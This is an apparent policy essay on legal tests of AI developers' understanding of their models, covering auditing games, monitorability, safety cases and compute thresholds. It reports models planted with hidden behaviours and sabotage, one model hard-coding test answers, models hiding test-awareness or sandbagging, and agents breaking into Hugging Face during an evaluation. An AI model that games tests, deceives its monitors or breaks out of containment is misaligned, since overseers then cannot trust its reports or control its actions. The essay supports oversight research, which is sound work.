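The fastest team found those documents with a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts about badly behaved AI worked just as well. The autoencoder had an advantage when the researchers started from a strange recipe. Searching for similar text turned up only more recipes, while the autoencoder showed features about grader errors, which the researchers could switch on and off to confirm that they caused the chocolate in the recipe. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four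 teams, and notes that a real flaw may not trace back to a small set of documents.

A team of people can play a particular auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, but automated auditors can repeat it thousands of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was correct.

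Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool gives the model the beginnings of many different texts and lets it continue them, without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but overall they did worse than the best tools that don't look inside the model. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed this in one of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in eight, and the text-continuation tool in 15.

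Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

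Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences, did better on a harder version of the 2025 game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors without access to the training data found the hidden goal in 12–15% of attempts with this tool and in under 3% without it. This is an advance on 2025, when the team without training data failed, but the auditors still missed the goal at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool gave no benefit when auditors could search only the initial training data, because that search worked well by itself.

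Auditors do much better against a model that doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught one of the three saboteurs, so a regulator that relied on automated audits would have missed the other two.

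To turn the game into a legal test, a regulator could hire an outside team to plant one flaw in each of 20 copies of the coding agent. It should add some clean copies, because auditors who accused every copy would otherwise get a perfect score. If the developer's auditors find 17 of the 20 flaws, they score 85%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is roughly 62% to 97%. Auditors who can detect only 70% of such flaws would find 17 or more about 11% of the time.

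Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If auditors find all n flaws, the lower end of the interval, r, satisfies

rⁿ = 0.025

For 20 flaws, r is about 83%. Auditors would have to find 72 flaws without a miss to show a detection rate above 95%, and 368 to show one above 99%.

The detection rate determines how much a clean search of the real model is worth. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the coding agent contains a hidden flaw. Auditors who detect 85% of flaws and never raise false alarms search it and find nothing. The chance of a flaw is now

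(0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90) ≈ 1.6%

A detection rate of 62% would lower the chance only to about 4%. A rate of 15%, the best that natural language autoencoders achieved without training data, would barely lower it, to 8.6%.

All this assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones, which is doubtful. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the strength of each quirk across methods, yet some versions were far easier to identify with interpretability tools than others. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, often made it harder to find. Quirks that a model learned from another model's answers were usually harder still.

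Planting a flaw can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that some released models had become much worse at ordinary conversation or wrote unnatural reasoning. In one set, a simple interpretability tool worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. A clumsily planted flaw may therefore be harder to find than a natural one, while other training methods leave obvious traces that make it easier to find. Evaluators can't correct a score for this without knowing whether the planted flaw was easier or harder to find than a natural one.

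A regulator can at least reject bad copies. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a planted model shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces natural-looking outputs and activations. They found that blending the altered weights with the original ones preserved more of the model's abilities. The outside team should use several training methods and report the score for each, because an average could hide that auditors find almost nothing in models trained with one of them.

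Auditors who have the original model could also look for differences between it and each copy, as in the main tests by Szablewski and colleagues. This shortcut is unavailable with natural flaws, because nobody has a clean version of a naturally flawed model. A legal test would therefore have to keep the original away from the auditors, which is awkward when the developer owns it.

Hubinger objected that auditing games test tools and do not measure how well anyone understands a particular model. Using copies of the developer's own model partly answers this, because the tools then have to work on that model. The objection still applies to any flaws the original already has. Even so, a developer that reports finding no flaws should have to show how often its search finds flaws that are present.

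### Scoring the explanation itself

A regulator could also ask the developer for an explanation and test whether it is true. One way to do this is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed. Longterm Wiki's *Causal Scrubbing* describes it as systematically replacing activations and measuring the effect on behaviour. Suppose the developer says that 20 of the coding agent's 1,000 components decide whether it runs a security check. The examiner replaces the activations of the other 980 components with activations from unrelated inputs. If the agent still makes the same decisions, the explanation passes.

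A developer can get a perfect score with a useless explanation by claiming that the whole model matters. The examiner then has nothing to replace, so the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. Hubinger says the method shows that an explanation is sufficient without showing that all of it is necessary.

An obvious repair is to penalise long explanations:

score = share of behaviour preserved − λ × share of the model named

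Suppose the 20-component explanation preserves 90% of the behaviour. With λ = 0.5, it scores 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, while the "everything matters" explanation scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. With λ = 0.05, the useless explanation scores higher, at 0.95 to about 0.90. The ranking changes at a λ of about 0.1, and a regulator could not determine from scientific facts which value to choose. In reply to Hubinger, a reader reported that Redwood was experimenting with a penalty of this kind. Redwood also required that an adversary be unable to change the result much by putting back parts classed as unimportant in the explanation.

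The result also depends on the inputs the examiner uses, so an explanation can pass while omitting behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. Hubinger also objected that causal scrubbing demands one particular kind of explanation, in terms of the model's internal parts. A law that required that kind of explanation would be a design standard, and a developer who understood the model in some other way would fail it.

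A standard could also test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in which a predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it. Any improvement is due to the explanation. An explanation such as "the whole model matters" would score close to zero because it wouldn't improve the guess.

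Evidence on whether explanations pass is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit for two Qwen models, even with a predictor as strong as Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The positive results came largely from decisions based on tables of facts, while the Qwen study examined mistakes and strange behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. The bank's coding agent is much more like the second case.

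A model can score well even if its behaviour is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately reports refusing any prompt that contains the word "bomb". The rule is a poor one, but the report is useful to an overseer. The paper also uses predictability as a training target, so a developer could train a model to produce explanations that score well.

Hubinger suggested two other ways to test an explanation. The first is to have developers show that they can fix a failure purely by removing training data, which would demonstrate that they know which data taught the model what. This requires retraining the model, which would usually be far too expensive. The second, which is practical today, is to require developers to explain every serious failure after it happens. Anthropic did roughly this when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to badly translated training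 examples, and the state laws already require developers to report serious incidents. But as Hubinger recognised, a duty to explain past failures cannot prevent the first irreversible one.

### A minimum level of monitorability

A law could require developers to publish how well a monitor detects specified kinds of bad behaviour by reading the coding agent's chain of thought. Alternatively, it could forbid them to release the agent if the monitor scores below a set minimum.

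Any score would have to include false alarms, because a detection rate alone can be very misleading. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. If the agent completes 100,000 tasks and sabotages ten of them, the monitor will catch about eight and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The bank's engineers would have to investigate more than 100 alarms for each real case, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

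A legal minimum based on results from early 2026 might now block the most capable models, or push regulators to lower it every few months. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, reports that reasoning models obeyed instructions about their chain of thought only 2.7% of the time at the median, compared with 49% for instructions about their final output. Models with so little control over their reasoning seemed unlikely to hide much in it, so a minimum might have looked easy to meet. By December, however, newer models were harder to monitor in AISI's tests.

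A model's written reasoning can also look fine when its internal computations show a problem. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding. Claude never mentioned the suspicion in writing, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed every case. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use.

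These percentages cannot serve as a legal limit either, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample from each transcript. On the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found less awareness with this method than the model had openly written down. They recommend using the figures only to compare one test or condition with another. A regulator could therefore ask developers to run the same monitoring tests on each new model and its predecessor, and to explain any decline.

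Developers can game the measurement by choosing behaviours that are easy to spot, or by testing with a better monitor than the one they use in practice. An outside body should therefore choose some of the behaviours and keep them secret until the test. It would also need the model's full chain of thought, because many commercial products show users only a summary.

### A written argument with its assumptions declared

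A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike in the other tests, the developer chooses what evidence to offer. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches a safety case for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A developer can argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it could scheme but not cause serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Evidence that the model is aligned can support any of these arguments.

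Splitting a vague claim into smaller ones makes it easier to check. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. For example, "The coding agent will not sabotage the bank" might become separate claims about what the agent can do, what the monitor can detect, and how quickly an engineer can shut the agent down.

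Developers could still hide a weak argument behind many test results. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that the law should require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their tests, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that the testers have found the model's full abilities.

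Suppose the bank's agent fails to switch off a simulated monitoring system, and the developer concludes that the agent could not switch off the real one. The developer would have to state its assumption that the real system is no easier to switch off. A reviewer might point out that the agent can edit the real monitor's configuration file. The reviewer could find this mistake without understanding the agent's weights, but might have missed it if the developer had published only a test score.

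Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for tests meant to give early warning about future models. One is that warning signs appear early enough for developers to stop before a model gains the dangerous ability. They think developers may be able to justify many assumptions about misuse by people, because testers can compare themselves with human attackers. They currently see no way to justify several of the assumptions about AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might find methods that no human tester would consider.

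They would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. If regulators applied that rule strictly today to models capable of serious autonomous harm, it would have much the same effect as the ban discussed in the previous section. Requiring developers only to declare their assumptions is a much smaller step, and any developer could comply. Even the answer "we cannot justify this" would be useful to a regulator, and harder to retract than a general statement that the model is safe.

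Developers can game a safety case mainly by writing it persuasively. They know far more about their models than reviewers do, and can leave out the assumption that matters most. There is much less experimental evidence for reviewing safety cases than for auditing games. Researchers could collect some by giving reviewers safety cases for models with planted flaws and counting how many the reviewers approve. Until then, a regulator should require developers to pay some of the reviewers' fees through an independent body, and let reviewers add assumptions that the developer omitted.

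### What a law could require now

| Test | Cost | Access needed | Resistance to gaming | Readiness in late 2026 | Legal role now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Low to moderate | Ability to run the model on new tests | Low without supervision and a control group | Ready for trials | Report results |
| Finding planted flaws | High | Weights, to plant flaws; training data helps auditors | Moderate if outsiders plant the flaws | Usable, but scores may not carry over to natural flaws | Require the exercise, with no pass mark |
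| Scoring an explanation | High for internal tests, lower for prediction | Activations for causal scrubbing | Low | Research only | None, except explaining incidents |
| Monitorability | Moderate | Full chain of thought, preferably internals too | Moderate if outsiders choose the behaviours | Measurable, but with no agreed minimum | Report results |
| Declared assumptions | Moderate, mostly expert time | Documents, test results and staff | Low without strong reviewers | Ready to declare, often impossible to justify | Require the declaration |

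These ratings are judgements, and the costs in particular would depend on the model. Planting flaws in a small open-weight model is cheap, but training and securing 20 altered copies of a frontier model would be a major project.

A standard could now require developers of the covered models to submit a safety argument that states its assumptions, and to let an outside team test whether their auditors find planted flaws. A regulator could refuse to allow a model's release if the developer did neither. Developers would still be free to use any method of understanding the model, as Hubinger wanted.

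Developers should report monitorability and prediction results without having to reach a set score. A minimum score would imply more precision than these measurements have, because they change with the choice of task, monitor or control group. The law should not require causal scrubbing for now, because a regulator would have to set a penalty for longer explanations and could not justify its choice.

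The audit score should also have no pass mark yet, but it could still have consequences. If a developer's auditors found only three of 20 planted flaws, the developer should not be able to cite their failure to find flaws in the real model as strong evidence of safety. Its written argument would have to rely on something else, such as tighter limits on what the coding agent can do without an engineer's approval.

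## Which models should the requirement cover?

Planting flaws in a frontier model and hiring auditors to look for them would be a major project, and it would not be worth doing for a spam filter. Legislators can choose which models to cover based on the computation used in training, what a model can do, the developer's size, or the risk of a particular use.

The EU already uses two of these criteria. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Risk in use is a sensible criterion for explanations of decisions, because a bank knows when it is refusing loans. It is a poor criterion for an understanding test, because a developer trains a general-purpose model before knowing who will use it or for what, and the bank usually has no access to the weights. If the model behind the bank's coding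 agent writes worse code when it detects no checks on its work, every other customer who uses the model for code has the same problem.

### The figures in law

Current laws and proposals mostly combine training compute with the developer's size. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the AI Act's text as amended to July 2026. Anthropic (2026) uses the same figure in its June proposal but adds a size test. Four US texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26: the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025); the amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); the Illinois General Assembly's bill, as the state Senate passed it; and the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House.

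| Law or proposal | Training compute | Developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10^25 | No test |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| California, New York and Illinois, main duties | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
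| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of an ordinary language model:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the bank's model has 500 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to trigger the EU's duties but too little to meet any of the US definitions. The US definitions also count later training, so if the developer then spent another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26.

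Size tests spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a company's size is a weak guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $3 billion from investors but no revenue would escape the main state duties and both upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's test, which counts either revenue or spending, would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. Spending is the better measure for a duty to understand models, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay people to study the result. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

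### Why compute is only a rough guide

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the state's definitions. The statute requires it to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify, because they often have to estimate it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) also cites Epoch but puts the number above 10^25 at 30 or more by June 2025.

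The three models above 10^26 in the CSIS count were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, although a month before the count its ability to find software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider government review of models before release. The most likely explanation is that outsiders could not estimate Mythos's compute. A regulator would need the developer's records to do so.

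Even an exact figure for computation would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 3.3 years. Anthropic gives these efficiency gains as a reason the law may eventually need a capability threshold.

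Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. The small model may have much of the larger one's ability with a hundredth of the computation, and the US definitions do not clearly count the computation used to train the larger model. An early version of New York's law had a separate tier for distilled models, but lawmakers removed it from the final version. CSIS points out that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss.

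Developers can also spend more computation when the model answers. Suppose a model solves a hard hacking problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.95^k

which is about 92% for 50 attempts. Someone who can check the answers automatically has a far more capable hacking tool, although nobody has trained the model any further.

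A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Sexton cites projections of 357 models above 10^25 operations by 2030, and 239 above 10^26. The threshold also misses efficient models that have become dangerous. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Raising it would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them, so they could address only the first problem.

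### Why capability is hard to write into law

Capability is much closer to what legislators care about, but a capability score depends partly on the tester's effort. In the example above, the score rises from 5% to 92% when the tester allows 50 attempts instead of one. Better prompts, extra training on the task, or software that lets the model use a computer can also raise the score. If a high score brings extra duties, the developer has a reason to put less effort into testing.

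Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, it also can no longer separate a model just above the legal threshold from one far above it, so a statute that named a benchmark would soon need amending. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by deliberately failing. Hubinger proposes training the model on the task, which should reveal many hidden abilities but requires time and good examples.

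A capability threshold also conflicts with California's preference for determining early which models are covered. A developer can calculate compute before training starts but can only guess at the model's abilities, so it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning which rules apply.

### Compute first, then capability

A two-stage test first uses a compute threshold, which is easy to apply, to select the models worth examining. Evaluators then test what those models can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has this structure. It would require any developer above a compute threshold to submit its models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

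EU law allows some exceptions to its compute threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that begin with the number of parameters, the data and the compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. These are mostly facts about how the developer built the model. The Commission made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according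 to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The first stage should err towards a low compute threshold, because evaluators can release a harmless model from further duties but will never examine a dangerous one that the compute test misses. This favours a threshold of 10^25 FLOP over 10^26. It also favours a power to call in smaller models for evaluation and a rule that a distilled model counts as part of its parent's family.

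Covering more models would lengthen the queue for evaluation. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each evaluation took four people two months, the unit could complete 54 a year if it did nothing else. A short screening test could clear most models, leaving the staff free to evaluate the rest.

For the second stage, regulators could borrow from companies' safety frameworks. California already requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use, and New York and Illinois will do so once their framework duties begin. Anthropic's earlier policies paired such thresholds with tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it, though it had not established that it did. A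 law should likewise cover models that cannot be shown to fall below its threshold. But it should not leave the thresholds to the companies, which can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the fifth version since September 2023.

### A ladder with three levels

The choice of which ability the threshold measures matters as much as the level at which it is set. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs strong safeguards against misuse, but testers can study that danger by observing how the model responds to requests. Hubinger's case for an understanding test concerns models that might act against their developer's wishes and hide it. The ladder below is therefore based on how well a model can work alone and evade oversight, and its numbers are invented.

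| Level | What evaluators find, using their best tools | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model completes fewer than half of a set of day-long software tasks by itself | Submit a safety argument that declares its assumptions |
| 2 | It completes at least half | Also let outsiders plant flaws, publish how many its auditors find, and report monitorability |
| 3 | It completes at least half, and evaluators cannot rule out that it evades a realistic copy of the developer's monitoring in 5% of attempts | Also answer set questions about hidden behaviour with evidence from inside the model, and accept limits on its use where that evidence is missing |

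The bank's model, at 4.5 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 and goes to the evaluators. It completes 60% of the software tasks, which puts it on at least Level 2. It then evades the copied monitoring in two of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the evaluators cannot rule out a true rate of 5%. In 200 more attempts, the model succeeds four times. With six successes in 300, the upper end of the interval falls to about 4.3%, and the model goes on Level 2. The law would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, or a developer could keep asking for more testing until it got a lucky result.

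This result could be too lenient. Suppose the model recognised the simulated bank as a test and usually behaved, but would evade the real monitoring in 10% of attempts. The bank would get an agent that belongs on Level 3 without anyone having examined the model's internals for signs of evasion. Evaluators could reduce this risk by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and repeating the attempts, as Anthropic's auditors have done. The regulator should also reopen the classification after a serious incident, or when the developer gives the model new tools.

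It could also be too strict. Suppose the copied monitoring had a software error that the real system lacked, and the model got past the copy nine times in 100. The evaluators would put the model on Level 3, and the bank would wait months for a tool that was no more dangerous than others already on sale. The developer needs a quick way to point out the error. Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment only after six months, by which time the model might be out of date.

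How much doubt should move a model up a level depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that it belongs on the higher level, the regulator should move it up when

p > cost of needless strictness / (cost of needless strictness + cost of leniency)

If wrongful leniency is 20 times as harmful as a needless delay, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a regulator that demands near-certainty before moving a model up treats needless delay as the worse mistake.

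Few developers could fully answer the Level 3 questions today, so in practice Level 3 would mostly mean limits on use, such as requiring an engineer to approve every change to the bank's code.

### Training, internal use or release

Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A requirement that began at release would not cover these models, and would give developers another reason to keep their strongest models in-house.

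EU law has roughly this gap, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The three state laws go further and require large developers to send officials summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would cover internal models only if they were "substantially riskier" than those the company serves to customers, which is what Axios described. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

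At the start of training there is no finished model to understand, but the developer could reasonably be required to notify the regulator, keep its training data searchable and save intermediate versions of the model, all of which would help auditors later. The full explainability requirement should begin when the company first gives the model real work, such as writing code for the company's own systems. An agent doing that work may be able to reach the model weights, the monitoring software and the training code for its successor, which a copy used by an outside customer, such as a bank, cannot.

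Researchers have to run a model to study it, so a law that banned all internal use until they understood the model would defeat its own purpose. The law should allow contained testing before then, but it should also set rules for containment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

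### Open weights and developers abroad

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, but if the company has published the weights, the copies people have downloaded will keep working. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore meet the full duty before publication. The FRONTIER Act counts the release of weights as a substantial modification, which calls for a new risk assessment. Evaluators should also test versions they have deliberately retrained, because users can retrain the model to remove safeguards or add abilities. But any outside researcher can examine the weights, so the developer's explanations will get much more checking than those for a closed model.

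Responsibility for altered versions is harder to assign. The US definitions count the computation used in later fine-tuning along with that of the original training run, but leave it unclear whether a small company that lightly adjusts someone else's open model becomes a frontier developer. Requiring that company to explain the whole model would be unreasonable. The company could instead compare its version with the original to show what its changes did, and take on the full duty only if those changes moved the model up a level.

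On paper, a law can easily cover foreign developers. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

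Enforcement depends on what the developer stands to lose. A foreign company with European customers will care about fines and about the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing in New York has little reason to hand over training data or let outsiders plant flaws. Its revenue might also be too low for New York's main duties to apply.

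A legislature could put some of the duty on companies in its jurisdiction. It could require a cloud provider that offered a foreign open-weight model to the bank to submit the model for capability testing and, if the model reached Level 2, to arrange the planted-flaw exercise. The provider could do this because it has the weights, but its auditors would probably find fewer flaws without the training data. If the foreign developer refused to help, the regulator could limit what banks and other businesses let the model do, but it could not stop someone from running the model on their own computers.

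## When should the requirement take effect?

The right start date depends on when interpretability will be good enough to support a demanding test and when models will be dangerous enough to need one. According to the best-known forecasts, models will become that dangerous before interpretability is good enough.

### Two forecasts

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also announced Anthropic's goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is less demanding, because a tool could detect most problems and still miss the rare one that matters most.

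Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed or dropped the 2027 goal since then. Its interpretability team's new focus on work that helps within 6 to 18 months fits the goal fairly well. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei listed interpretability among four areas that would benefit from extra time, so he presumably did not think the job was nearly done. A Google DeepMind team had already stopped aiming for the kind of complete account that his longer bet might need, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

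Capability forecasts have moved in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. Even the most bullish of them gave just a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

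By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

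*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey that includes many sceptics, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many of these revisions respond to the same METR estimate, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, and a forecast that moves by a year in three months could move back.

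In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to come more slowly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

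If they are right, legislators have more time to deal with customers' use of AI than with developers' own use. The bank might take years to hand its engineering to a coding agent, while the agent's developer can use a new model in its own research the day after training ends. Kapoor would also see less reason to wait for better interpretability tools, since he told VentureBeat, in *The interpretable AI playbook*, that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

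If both Amodei's bet and the November forecast are right, superhuman AI researchers will exist for roughly two to eight years before anyone can reliably scan them for problems. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warned that a gap like this would force policymakers either to deploy powerful systems that nobody understands or to slow down and fall behind. The memo attributes the five-to-ten-year estimate to "AI companies", but cites only Amodei's essay for it.

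AI could narrow the gap by speeding up interpretability research as well. If it doubled the pace from now on, the 40 months left until April 2030 would shrink to 20, and a reliable scan could be ready by August 2028. That would still be too late for a model that arrives in 2027. Doubling may also be optimistic, because it is often hard to check whether an explanation of a model is right, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

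### Too early or too late

A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

An explainability requirement could take effect too early or too late. Legislators who wrote one in 2023 would have had little idea what to ask for, and researchers would have had little worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares aligning the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Legislators who wait until 2031 may face stronger opposition from businesses that depend on the models. If the bank gives its coding agent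 only a few small jobs this year, a law that suspends the agent will cause little disruption. In five years, the bank may employ nobody who can maintain its software without the agent, in which case it will lobby hard against any suspension.

Legislators also learn less from waiting here than they usually do. They can learn what harm a product causes by watching people use it, but they will learn how to test a developer's understanding of its model only if somebody does the research.

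### Amodei's change of position

Amodei's response to the dilemma has changed with the evidence. In April 2025 he wanted governments to require disclosure, and he was "quite skeptical" that anyone could slow AI down. Given the money at stake, he wrote, it would be like trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He thought compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. In January 2026 he was still asking for transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

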